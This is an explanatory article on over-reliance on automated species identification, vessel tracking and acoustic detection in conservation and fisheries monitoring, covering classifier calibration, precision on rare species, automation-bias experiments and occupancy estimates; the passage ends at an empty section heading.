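# Over-reliance on automated systems in conservation and fisheries monitoring

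## How wildlife, fish and forests are monitored by machine, and where people check the results

Over-reliance on automated systems in conservation and fisheries monitoring means placing more trust in software that identifies animals, counts fish or maps cleared land than checks of its results can justify. Agencies and researchers adopted this software because cameras, microphones and satellites now collect more material than people can review. The software sorts the material, and people check some of it. Mistakes that these checks miss can end up in population estimates, fishing rules or enforcement cases.

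Ecologists have used computer models for decades. According to *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, a review by Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in the Journal of Applied Ecology, these models once served mainly to analyse past data, but in the 2020s their output began to go straight into operations. That output now includes intrusion alerts, near-real-time maps of land-use change, population trends for policy reports and a first sorting of species by extinction risk. The review finds little agreement on how to interpret or act on these products, and many uses of sound and images have no standard way to detect and report errors. It shows that the practice is spreading but does not show how far, because it gathers published work and does not count the decisions that rest on AI.

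### From sensor to decision

A camera trap is a camera, usually fixed to a tree, that takes a short burst of pictures when something warm moves in front of it. People choose where to put it, and software then does much of the work. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, describe how this works with SpeciesNet, a free Google model. A companion program, MegaDetector, finds the images that contain animals and locates the animals within them. SpeciesNet then assigns each animal one of 2,498 categories and a confidence score. On camera-trap projects kept out of its training, the system found 99.4% of the images with animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. Out of 100 animals, about 78 get the correct species name, four or five get a wrong one and 17 get none.

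The confidence score is usually not a probability, though it looks like one. *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024), which concerns a program that identifies birds by sound, describes such scores as unitless. A higher score generally means a more reliable label, but how much more reliable varies by species. A score is a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the clips that score 0.8 for a given bird contain that bird.

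Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, tested four classifiers against recordings that experts had annotated. Two were mostly overconfident and two underconfident, and the error varied between datasets and species. Overconfidence is worse for anyone planning checks, because a wrong label with a high score is never sent for human review. The remedy they tested, Platt scaling, needs only a small set of hand-labelled clips. A classifier normally turns its raw output z into a score σ(z), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Platt scaling uses σ(z/T + b) instead, where T stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them up or down. Fitting T and b to ten minutes of labelled recordings significantly improved calibration.

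Someone must also choose a threshold, the score below which the system discards a label or passes the record to a person. Wildlife Insights, which has used SpeciesNet since 2019, withholds species labels below 65% confidence and blank labels below 95%, according to its user guide, *Reviewing Identifications*. The higher threshold for blanks is sensible because few people will reopen a picture filed as blank. A reviewer can accept the label, correct it or mark the image as blank, and can also group pictures taken up to ten minutes apart and apply one name to the whole group. Either way, the reviewer's name replaces "Computer vision" as the author of the identification, so that field doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the picture or approved the label in bulk.

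Many projects have a person check the labels at this point. Idaho's wildlife agency uses SpeciesNet for a first pass, then has people verify the results, and The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) describes human review as still a common last step before analysis. Analysts then use the labels to estimate quantities such as occupancy, the share of surveyed sites where a species is present. They can compare the estimate with one from hand-labelled data, but they are no longer looking at individual pictures.

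Electronic monitoring uses cameras and sensors on fishing boats to record the catch. Reviewers once watched all the footage, but software now partly sorts it. For satellite maps of land use, the most important check is a comparison with conditions on the ground. Some newer devices classify data on the spot and transmit only a selection. Ammar and colleagues note that auditing these devices depends on a log of the data they discarded.

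A decision can quickly follow a detection. Off the eastern United States, buoys and underwater gliders listen for North Atlantic right whales, and an analyst reviews the detections. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Help Endangered Whales*, a confirmed call starts a 15-day Slow Zone, in which the US fisheries agency asks ships to stay away or keep to 10 knots. After a buoy detection on 24 March 2026, NOAA Fisheries' *Two New Right Whale Slow Zones* (2026) announced one southwest of Nantucket that ran to 8 April. The analyst's review guards against false alarms but doesn't catch whales that the detector misses. *Long-term passive acoustic recordings track the changing distribution*, a study of recordings from 2004 to 2014, compared its automated detector with a full manual check at three sites. The detector missed 31% of the days on which right whales were present, more often on days with few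 calls.

Ammar and colleagues recommend setting separate thresholds for detections and decisions, and agreeing on the decision threshold beforehand with the people who will use the results. A score high enough to send a picture to a reviewer may be far too weak to justify a prosecution. In the British Bat Survey, their main example, detections can inform population indicators but not enforcement.

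### Precision, recall and rare species

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as a lynx in a photo of a bobcat. A false negative is a real case that the system misses. False positives lower precision, the share of the system's reports that are correct, and false negatives lower recall, the share of real cases that it finds.

Neither ratio determines the other, and for rare species they can differ widely. Suppose a project has 10,000 images, of which 100 show a rare species. The classifier's recall is 95%, and it mislabels 2% of the other images as that species.

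| | Species present | Species absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as the species | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not reported | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 95/293, or about 32%, so about two in three reports are wrong. The classifier seems excellent, but the species is rare. Precision equals rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)), where r is recall, f is the share of other images that the classifier mislabels, and π is the share of images that really show the species. If π rises from 1% to 10% and the classifier stays the same, precision rises to 84%. Precision measured at a site where the animal is common is therefore a poor guide to precision at a site where it is scarce.

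*Seasonal and diel acoustic presence of North Atlantic minke whales* tested an automated detector, developed for the western Atlantic, on 2,400 hours of sound from the North Sea. The detector flagged 322 hours, but only about 64 of them were correct, a precision of 20%. Its recall was 74%, and its false positive rate, the share of whale-free hours it wrongly flagged, was only 11%. Most of the false reports came from ship noise and seismic surveys.

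Lowering the threshold misses fewer animals but lets in more false reports, as *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* explains for BirdNET. Raising it has the opposite effect. Missed animals are also harder to find than false reports. In the invented example, a person who looks at all 293 reported images removes every false positive, but the five missed animals are among 9,707 images that nobody has a reason to open. A random check of 500 of those images would find none of the five about three times in four.

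### Automation bias

Checking helps only if the checker is ready to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, when other available evidence should raise doubt. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe its two forms using research on pilots. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. In a simulator, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came, as when a pilot doesn't correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

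Both errors can occur in monitoring. A reviewer makes the first by accepting the software's "lynx" label on a picture that plainly shows a bobcat, and the second by passing over another visible animal because the software drew no box around it. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence, which they liken to negligence, from people who see it and still defer to the machine.

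By their definition, the term applies only when contrary evidence is available, and it excludes errors caused by an impossible workload. If a project deletes every picture that its software classes as empty, for example, a reviewer who never learns of a missed animal has shown no bias, and training that reviewer to be more sceptical will not help. Some people make the opposite error and, after watching a program fail, reject its advice even where it does better than they do.

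### Three sources of undetected error

An undetected error is a mistake that reaches an estimate or decision because no step in the process would have revealed it. Automation bias can cause this, but an attentive reviewer can miss such errors too.

The most familiar source of error is a wrong label. An audit can measure these errors if someone independently checks a sample of results from the place being monitored, including records the system did not report. The British Ornithologists' Union's *Optimizing BirdNET* reports that BirdNET performs noticeably worse in Africa and Asia than in Europe and the Americas, probably because sound libraries hold fewer African and Asian recordings. A classifier cannot correctly name a species missing from its list, whatever its confidence score, so an Australian group retrained SpeciesNet on animals such as the musky rat-kangaroo.

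A correct label can also mislead when someone uses it to answer a different question, and a better classifier would not prevent this. Software can tell from a vessel's movements whether it is fishing, but Welch, Ames and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harnessing AI to map global fishing vessel activity* that this reveals little about which species it is catching. They also note that a vessel's failure to broadcast its position does not prove a crime, and they advise using AI to identify high-risk vessels but inspecting the cargo before prosecuting.

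Sensors also leave gaps in coverage. Public maps of fishing have drawn mostly on the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that ships carry to avoid collisions. The transponder does not use AI, but programs now interpret the tracks. Roughly 98% of the world's 4.9 million fishing vessels do not publicly broadcast their position, according to Welch and colleagues, and under 1% of boats shorter than 12 metres carry AIS.

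Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, measured part of the gap by using deep learning to find vessels in satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 and matching them against 53 billion AIS positions. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. This is lower than the 98% figure because radar detects mainly vessels longer than 15 metres, while the 98% figure includes every small boat. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia fish about equally, but with radar, Asia accounts for 70% of the fishing vessels detected. Finding this error required a second sensor, since each AIS track might be accurate and checking the tracks more carefully would not have revealed the missing vessels.

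Vessels also go untracked in protected waters. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin and colleagues, 2025) reports industrial fishing in 47% of coastal marine protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67% of the vessel detections there had no match in public tracking. A separate radar study found vessels in 163 protected areas where AIS showed none, according to a release on EurekAlert!, though it also found that fishing was rare in strongly protected areas. Radar misses vessels too. The images Paolo and colleagues used cover just over 15% of the ocean, where most industrial activity takes place, and the method detects a little over 70% of 25-metre vessels. Small-scale fisheries, which land nearly a third of the world's seafood, are largely outside both systems.

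### How automation displaces local knowledge

People nearby already know some of what the sensors miss. Local and traditional knowledge is what fishers, farmers and Indigenous communities know about a place from long use and observation, often passed down through generations. Automation can displace this knowledge without anyone deciding to exclude it.

Automated monitoring can replace people in the field. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of a panel of 27 conservation scientists and AI specialists. The panel recommends AI cameras on fishing boats to monitor seabird deaths, because placing observers aboard is expensive and dangerous. Those are good reasons, but an observer can also ask questions and notice things that nobody planned to record. An article on iAfrica describes an ecologist who learns from local people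 during a survey that farming is due to expand. The 2024 panel also worries that it will become harder to fund field studies and participatory research.

An organisation also misses knowledge when it accepts only evidence that a machine can read. The Irish Times' *Ecologists are leaving the field as AI moves in* (2026) describes how decades of publicly funded survey records in Ireland sit in filing cabinets and PDF files while planners decide on incomplete information. What fishers know but have never written down is even harder to include. Reynolds and colleagues warn of systems, built far from the area concerned, that identify an offence and trigger enforcement but take no account of local circumstances. Ammar and colleagues observe that even though Indigenous peoples and local communities often provide the biodiversity records that train AI, they keep little control over how those records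 are used.

Finally, people lose skills they stop using, and they need those skills to check automated results. The British Trust for Ornithology's *Auditing recordings* tells users of its sound classifiers not to accept an identification unless they could make it themselves by looking at the recording. The Conversation's *AI in nature conservation* warns that automated identification could add to a decline in taxonomic knowledge, which is needed to correct the software. It says this decline is already more severe in species-rich, low-income African countries. These are informed fears, but neither that article nor the panel measured a loss of skill. Some firms still check the results by hand. Andrew Speer, of the Irish consultancy Scott Cawley, told The Irish Times that his team used AI to pull the relevant clips from 47 hours of bat footage and then audited the results manually, because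 an ecologist has to answer for every data point in a planning dispute.

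## An experiment on people checking AI suggestions

A manual audit like Speer's is useful only if the person doing it rejects the software's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this by asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports.

### The task

Each participant saw ten emissions tables, one per screen. Each table came with a suggestion, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The scopes are standard categories: a company's direct emissions (Scope 1), those from the electricity it buys (Scope 2), and others along its supply chain (Scope 3). The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, without using an AI, so they could control which were wrong, and they modelled the errors on those of real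 language models. The correct answers came from earlier work by experts. The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies.

The researchers randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. To test whether a first impression of the AI would last, the researchers made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Some could also earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

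Only the remaining seven tables counted towards the results. Four had a wrong suggestion and three had a correct one. Accuracy was the share of the seven that a participant judged correctly. The researchers also measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted, and overcorrection, the share of correct suggestions that a participant rejected. Accepting every suggestion would give an accuracy of 43%, and rejecting every one would give 57%.

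### What made people miss errors

| Difference between participants | Wrong suggestions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Had to type the correct value after a rejection | More | 68%, against 66% without the requirement; no difference in the regression |
| First three suggestions all wrong rather than all correct | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |
| Could earn a bonus | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |
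| More favourable attitude to AI | More | Lower |

The typing requirement made people reject fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, so accuracy did not fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra effort. That claim is right, but it doesn't cover the drop in wrongly rejected values. Whether the trade-off is bad for a project depends on whether false positives or false negatives do it more harm.

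Camera-trap reviewers also have more work to do when they reject a suggestion, because they can accept a label with a click but usually have to work out the right species if they reject it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are correct and another supply the corrections.

The kind of error mattered far more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Accuracy was 21% on one table where the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for electricity.

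Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, the researchers asked a separate pool of people six questions about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them went on to do the task. The more sceptical half were more accurate overall, rejecting more correct suggestions but missing fewer wrong ones. The paper plots the size of this effect but gives no percentages. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people might explain their results. Participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those favourable to AI.

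The evidence on whether people who took longer missed fewer errors was mixed. Participants spent an average of about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and their total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. But when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, people who took longer were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones.

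The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, which limits what it can show about automation bias. Accepting a wrong suggestion could count as automation bias, because the contrary evidence was on the screen. But someone who did not understand the accounting rules might have made the same mistake without the AI. The 31% figure probably includes both deference to the AI and lack of knowledge, and the design cannot separate them.

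### Trail-camera photos with machine-drawn boxes

In a US Geological Survey publication, *Evaluating a tandem human-machine approach to labelling of wildlife*, Clarfeld, Sirén and colleagues (2023) had six people label photos from 12 sites in Vermont and Maine using three methods. One method showed them boxes that the software MegaDetector had drawn around animals, people and vehicles. The boxes made labelling more efficient when the software was right, but its errors could make labelling slower than it was without help. MegaDetector drew boxes around nothing in 4.2% of its predictions and missed something in 3.6%.

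The study measured speed, not whether people accepted wrong answers. The delay may mean that people noticed the mistakes and stopped to fix them, which would be reassuring. But someone who accepted an empty result without looking for the missed animal would lose no time and would appear efficient. With only six participants, the study also gives little evidence of how much people differ.

### Tests with wild animals and birds

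Few experiments have deliberately shown people wrong AI answers about wildlife. The closest to ordinary camera-trap work is *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), in which 198 Prolific participants judged whether photos from the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photos on which a real AI model had low confidence and was right half the time. Each participant saw some photos with the model's prediction, some with a note that the model had deferred to a human, some with both and some with neither.

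On photos the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants in the other conditions averaged 50.6% on those photos. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

Bondi and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the difference. The same photos tended to be difficult for both people and the model. Without any message, participants already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photos it got right, so its advice could correct few answers. They agreed on only 44.9% of the photos it got wrong, so its advice could mislead them more often. Participants also followed the model more when they were less sure of themselves. Telling people that the model had deferred, while hiding its prediction, produced the highest accuracy, 61.9%,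 compared with 58.4% with no message.

While that experiment tested whether people could see an animal, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could name it. The 342 online participants sorted ten photos of birds into Le Conte's sparrows and Savannah sparrows. The AI was right on eight of the ten. Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's label, and others also saw which features it had detected, such as a striped chest. Some of this last group could change the listed features and watch the label update.

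When the AI was right, seeing its label raised accuracy from 74% to 85%, and seeing the features as well raised it to about 90%. When the AI was wrong, no group's accuracy differed significantly from that of people working alone. This is weak evidence that wrong labels do no harm, because each person saw only two of them. Based on the published averages, people who saw only the label got about 55% of those photos right, against about 69% for people without help. Part of that gap may be due to the researchers excluding people who failed the attention checks. Far more people failed them in the unaided group, so those who remained may have been unusually careful.

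About a third of the participants who could question the AI by changing the features never did so. The rest reached 86% accuracy overall, significantly better than people who saw only the label, though this may be because they were more motivated.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied how incorrect AI explanations affected 136 people of differing expertise as they identified birds. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a bird experiment of this type in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

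Wrong labels are hardest to reject when two species look alike. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that participants most often got wrong. With one classifier, 21 people failed to reject "Western gull" for a California gull, and with another, 17 failed to reject "common tern" for a Forster's tern. These are counts, not rates, but they fit the pattern in the emissions task, where people caught visible errors and missed those that took specialist knowledge to see.

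### Naturalist apps

Millions of wildlife records now come from apps that suggest a species to the user. There is little evidence on how often users accept wrong suggestions, and most of it comes from interviews or from records collected for other purposes.

*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound. Most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten, yet many checked its answers by comparing their photo with reference pictures, looking for a bird the app had identified by sound, or asking a more experienced birder. Some discarded any identification they could not confirm. Users who knew little about birds could not check answers in these ways. One said the app had been perfect as far as they could tell, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making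 mistakes." These were keen users describing their own habits, and people who accept answers without thinking are unlikely to report it.

Some of these identifications reach eBird, a database of sightings that scientists also use. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID* page warns users not to add every bird the app suggests. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* says experts worry that errors will enter the database, which automatically alerts other birders to reports of unusual species. Neither source gives an error rate.

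On iNaturalist, users post photos of plants and animals, software suggests a name, and other users confirm or dispute it. A record becomes "Research Grade" when enough of them agree. *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* examined 105,218 records of a group of wildflowers that are hard to tell apart. First identifications that came from the software matched the later Research Grade name 53.3% of the time, compared with 48.5% for other first identifications.

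The software therefore seems to do slightly better than unaided users, but the comparison has two weaknesses. People choose when to use the software, so the two sets of photos may differ. The Research Grade name can also depend on the software's suggestion, so a mistake that other users confirm would count as a match. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that users do confirm the software's mistakes, which often put European or North American names on animals photographed in Brazil, but it does not say how often users confirm them. *Quantifying error in occurrence data* presents this as less of a concern, citing work suggesting that the software has less influence after the first identification than critics have assumed.

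### Do the results apply to trained ecologists?

None of these experiments inserted wrong species labels into the normal work of a sizeable group of ecologists and counted how many they accepted. Bondi and colleagues came closest by asking two people who worked with the Serengeti photos to take their survey. The note about deferral helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat from those in the main group, and two people are too few to settle the question.

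Research in other fields suggests that experts would do better than online workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Three others gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on familiar tasks. Ecologists who must defend their records in planning disputes have a reason to check them carefully that online workers paid £1.95 do not have.

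People can also rely too little on AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. By contrast, in a hiring experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. These results differ too much for an acceptance rate from one kind of work to be applied to another.

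Experts also misidentify species. *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* tested 17 surveyors on pictures, with no AI involved. Those with at least 20 years' experience did best but averaged only 89.6%, and the differences between experience groups were not significant. Some of the AI errors that an ecologist accepts will be mistakes the ecologist would have made without the AI.

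Real monitoring work also differs from the experiment in ways that could make checking worse. Four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions task were wrong, as were two in ten in the sparrow task, but only about one in 18 of SpeciesNet's species names was wrong in its developers' tests. A reviewer who has just approved a long run of correct labels may be less alert to the next mistake, and ten tables are too few to show this. Beck and colleagues say that a longer task might have shown effects of fatigue, and that experts and volunteers may behave differently from online workers.

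The percentages from the emissions task are therefore weak evidence about ecologists. The finding that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting takes more effort has better support, because survey researchers had already found the same habit in other work. A monitoring project could test its own reviewers by planting a few wrong labels among the real ones and counting how many they miss.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

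Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not limit how many wrong outputs overseers may accept or require anyone to count them.

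The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Most wildlife and fisheries monitoring would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It typically concerns decisions about people. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives CV sorting, exam marking and loan applications as examples. Software that identifies animals in photos or counts fish on a deck fits none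 of these headings. The same cameras might come under the Act if their purpose changed, for example if a vessel owner used AI to evaluate the crew's work, or if police used it to judge the reliability of evidence in a criminal case about illegal fishing.

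## Camera-trap surveys analysed without human review

Human reviewers miss some of the software's mistakes, and waiting for them can delay a survey's results by months. In a 2026 paper in the Journal of Applied Ecology, Daniel Thornton, an ecologist at Washington State University, and his colleagues tested whether a survey could do without human review. They ran nearly four million camera-trap images through SpeciesNet without correcting its labels, then compared the estimates with those from expert labels of the same images. The two matched in roughly 85–90% of cases, according to *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*, Ferguson's account of the study for the university. This is strong evidence for removing the human check, but it depends on how one kind of statistical model handles errors, and it doesn't cover every animal.

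### Three surveys without a reviewer

Thornton's team normally spends six or seven months, and sometimes a year, identifying the animals in a survey before analysis can begin. Undergraduates label the pictures and a graduate student checks the labels. Earlier software could remove the blank pictures, often 60–70% of the total, but left tens of thousands for people to identify. SpeciesNet, which Google trained on 65 million labelled images, can process at least 250,000 images a day on a low-end gaming graphics card, according to Birch and Morris. At that rate, the largest of the three surveys would take about a week.

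According to *WSU's AI Revolution*, a summary of the paper on the university jobs site AcademicJobs, 638 cameras in Washington state took about 1.8 million images, 263 in Montana's Glacier National Park took about 1.7 million, and 326 in Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve took about 280,000. The study covered mammals heavier than 1 kg, including lynx and bobcat in Washington and jaguars and tapirs in Guatemala.

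MegaDetector found and cropped the animals, SpeciesNet identified them, and automatic rules then cleaned up the labels. One rule discarded labels below a confidence threshold (the researchers used 50%, 85% and 95%). Another replaced doubtful species labels with a broader group, such as the genus. The rules also excluded species not known to live in the area and made labels consistent within each burst of pictures.

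The researchers fitted one set of occupancy models to these labels and another to the expert labels. The two sets agreed on the direction of an effect, such as whether a species becomes more common at higher elevations, in 83–97% of comparisons. Chance would give about 50%. Estimated occupancy differed by an average of 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated chance of detecting a species differed by less than 0.02. These results held even though about 20% of the identifications were wrong. The error rate in SpeciesNet's own tests was far lower, at one wrong name in 18, though the two figures may count different mistakes.

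The failures involved rare species, such as the margay, a small spotted cat, and species that look alike. The software confused bobcats with lynx and mistook domestic goats for mountain goats. AcademicJobs also reports that the AI modelled the distributions of lynx and bobcat in Washington accurately. A distribution map can be accurate despite many wrong labels, but a manager responsible for the threatened Canada lynx would need separate results for that species, because averages across species can hide such errors. A difference of 0.05 matters little for a species found at 60% of sites, but it would double the estimate for one found at 5%.

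Thornton's team used multi-species models, which estimate all the species together and pull the figures for rarely seen ones towards the group average. This steadies the estimates, but it may also have brought the AI and expert results for rare species closer together than a separate model for each species would have. Dan Morris, who helped create SpeciesNet at Google, co-wrote the paper.

### Why occupancy models forgive misses

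An occupancy model estimates the share of sites a species uses, allowing for surveys that miss it. It requires repeated surveys of each site, such as several weeks of pictures from one camera, and assumes that whether the species occupies a site doesn't change during that time. In the simplest version, ψ (psi) is the probability that the species uses a site, and p is the probability of recording it in a given week at a site it uses.

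If a camera runs for five weeks and records the species only in the second and fifth, the probability of that record is ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)(1 − p)p, or ψp²(1 − p)³, assuming the weeks are independent. If the camera never records the species, the species may use the site but go unrecorded every week, which has probability ψ(1 − p)⁵, or it may not use the site, which has probability 1 − ψ. The model adds these two probabilities. A computer then finds the values of ψ and p that make the records from all the cameras most probable.

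An occupancy model can use sites with several detections and several gaps to estimate how often the cameras miss the species, and therefore how many occupied sites never produced a detection. If the weekly probability of detecting the species at an occupied site, p, is 0.5, the chance of missing it for ten weeks running is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Software that overlooks half of the detections lowers p to 0.25 and raises that chance to about 6%. The model can allow for this because it estimates the lower p from the same data.

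The standard occupancy model allows for missed detections but not for false reports. Its formula for a site with a detection has no term for an unoccupied site, so a single wrong label counts as proof that the species is there. If an empty site has a 1% chance of a false report each week, its chance of at least one in 20 weeks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Extending a survey to reduce the chance of missing the species entirely therefore raises the chance of a false record.

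False reports inflate occupancy estimates most for rare species, because those species are absent from more sites. Suppose 100 cameras run for 20 weeks, with a 50% weekly chance of detecting the species at sites it uses (p = 0.5) and a 1% weekly chance of a false report at sites it doesn't. If the species uses 80 sites, false reports add about four more, and the model estimates occupancy at about 84%. If it uses only 20, false reports add about 15, and the estimate is about 35% instead of 20%. In the second case, the model would also estimate p at about 0.31, because it treats each site with a lone false report as an occupied site where the animal is hard to detect.

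A small error rate per picture can also produce false records in many weeks. Suppose a camera used to survey a rare species takes 100 pictures of other animals a week, and the software mislabels one in 1,000 of them as the rare species. If the mistakes are independent, about 10% of weeks will contain a false record.

Many wrong labels do no harm. If the software mistakes a deer for an elk at a site that elk also visited that week, the weekly record for elk stays the same. Ferguson attributes the robustness of Thornton's results to repeated observations, which explains why the models tolerated missed animals. The models depended on the automatic rules to limit false reports. A range map can stop the software from reporting a jaguar in Washington, but it can't help the software tell lynx from bobcat where both live.

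### Volunteers and software in Doñana National Park

The results were less favourable in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025), which compared volunteers with two AI programs. Three mammal specialists had labelled the 51,588 images, which came from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park, south-western Spain. The images fell into seven classes: empty, human (including vehicles), deer, wild boar, red fox, badger, and hare or rabbit. About 31,000 were empty and 13,000 showed deer, but only 129 showed badgers.

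The volunteers worked through Zooniverse, a website where members of the public help with research. Each saw one image at a time and could call an animal unrecognisable. An image left the queue once two people had marked it as human, three had marked it as empty, or five had agreed on another label. After 15 answers, it was given the majority label, if there was one.

One of the AI programs, EfficientNet, classified whole images, and the researchers had trained it largely on other pictures from the same area. The other, DeepFaune, first found the animal and then classified that part of the picture. EfficientNet could process in 21 hours what had taken the volunteers 443 days.

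The AI programs generally found more of the animals, but the volunteers' reports were more often right. Santoro and colleagues express the differences as odds. If 90% of badger reports are correct, for example, the odds are 9 to 1. The table converts their figures from a logarithmic scale.

| Animal | Images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badger | 129 | AI programs higher; odds 11 to 13 times the volunteers' | Volunteers higher; odds 19 to 29 times the AI programs' |
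| Hare or rabbit | 439 | EfficientNet higher; odds 3 times the volunteers' | Volunteers higher; odds 15 to 27 times the AI programs' |
| Red fox | 998 | DeepFaune higher; odds about twice the volunteers' | Volunteers higher; odds about 7 times the AI programs' |
| Wild boar | 1,171 | AI programs higher | Volunteers higher than EfficientNet; odds 10 times as high |

These ratios are uncertain because some animals appeared in few pictures. The volunteers' advantage over DeepFaune on badgers could be from about 4 to 200 times.

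At night, the volunteers found fewer of the animals and other targets, and the AI programs' labels were less often right. The cameras use an infrared flash in the dark, which produces black-and-white images that can be of lower quality. The accuracy of the label "empty" fell most. The odds that a picture labelled empty really was empty were about a tenth of the daytime odds. A project that deletes "empty" pictures without checking them would therefore lose pictures of nocturnal animals in particular.

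The researchers then fitted occupancy models to the first 30 days of data. The table shows the median estimate across the park, as a percentage.

| Animal | Expert labels | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Wild boar | 90 | 90 | 83 | 83 |
| Badger | 76 | 83 | 54 | 69 |
| Hare or rabbit | 24 | 17 | 55 | 76 |

Red fox is missing because the paper prints the wild boar figures again in its place.

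All the methods worked for deer, which were almost everywhere. For hares and rabbits, DeepFaune's estimate was more than three times the experts'. Rabbits are the main prey of the Iberian lynx, and disease has sharply reduced rabbit numbers. A manager who trusted DeepFaune's estimate might conclude that lynx had food across most of the park.

The badger results show that misses and false reports affect occupancy estimates differently. The volunteers missed far more badger pictures than either AI program did, yet their occupancy estimate was closest to the experts'. The AI estimates were too low for the park as a whole but too high in areas with few badgers. DeepFaune's best-fitting model showed no geographical pattern in where badgers lived, while the expert labels showed a change from east to west.

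Santoro and colleagues also simulated surveys with known answers. They created a landscape of 10,000 cells, sampled 200 sites five times each, and added errors so that recall and precision each ranged from 50% to 100%. Precision had about 23 times as much effect on the accuracy of the estimates as recall did. When precision was low, estimates got worse as the species became easier to detect. This is partly a result of the design, because at 50% precision each additional true detection brings a false one with it. The simulation also scattered false reports at random, while real ones may cluster where a look-alike species is common.

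Several differences could explain why Thornton's results were better. His surveys had at least seven times as many cameras, and his rules removed many doubtful labels. Santoro and colleagues set DeepFaune's confidence threshold at 0.25, the lowest it allows, which probably let in many false reports. They also didn't test SpeciesNet. Their results show that unreviewed labels can badly distort an estimate, but not that SpeciesNet with strict rules would have done so in Doñana. Local training did not ensure reliable results either, since EfficientNet was trained mainly on pictures from the area.

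### Models that allow for false reports

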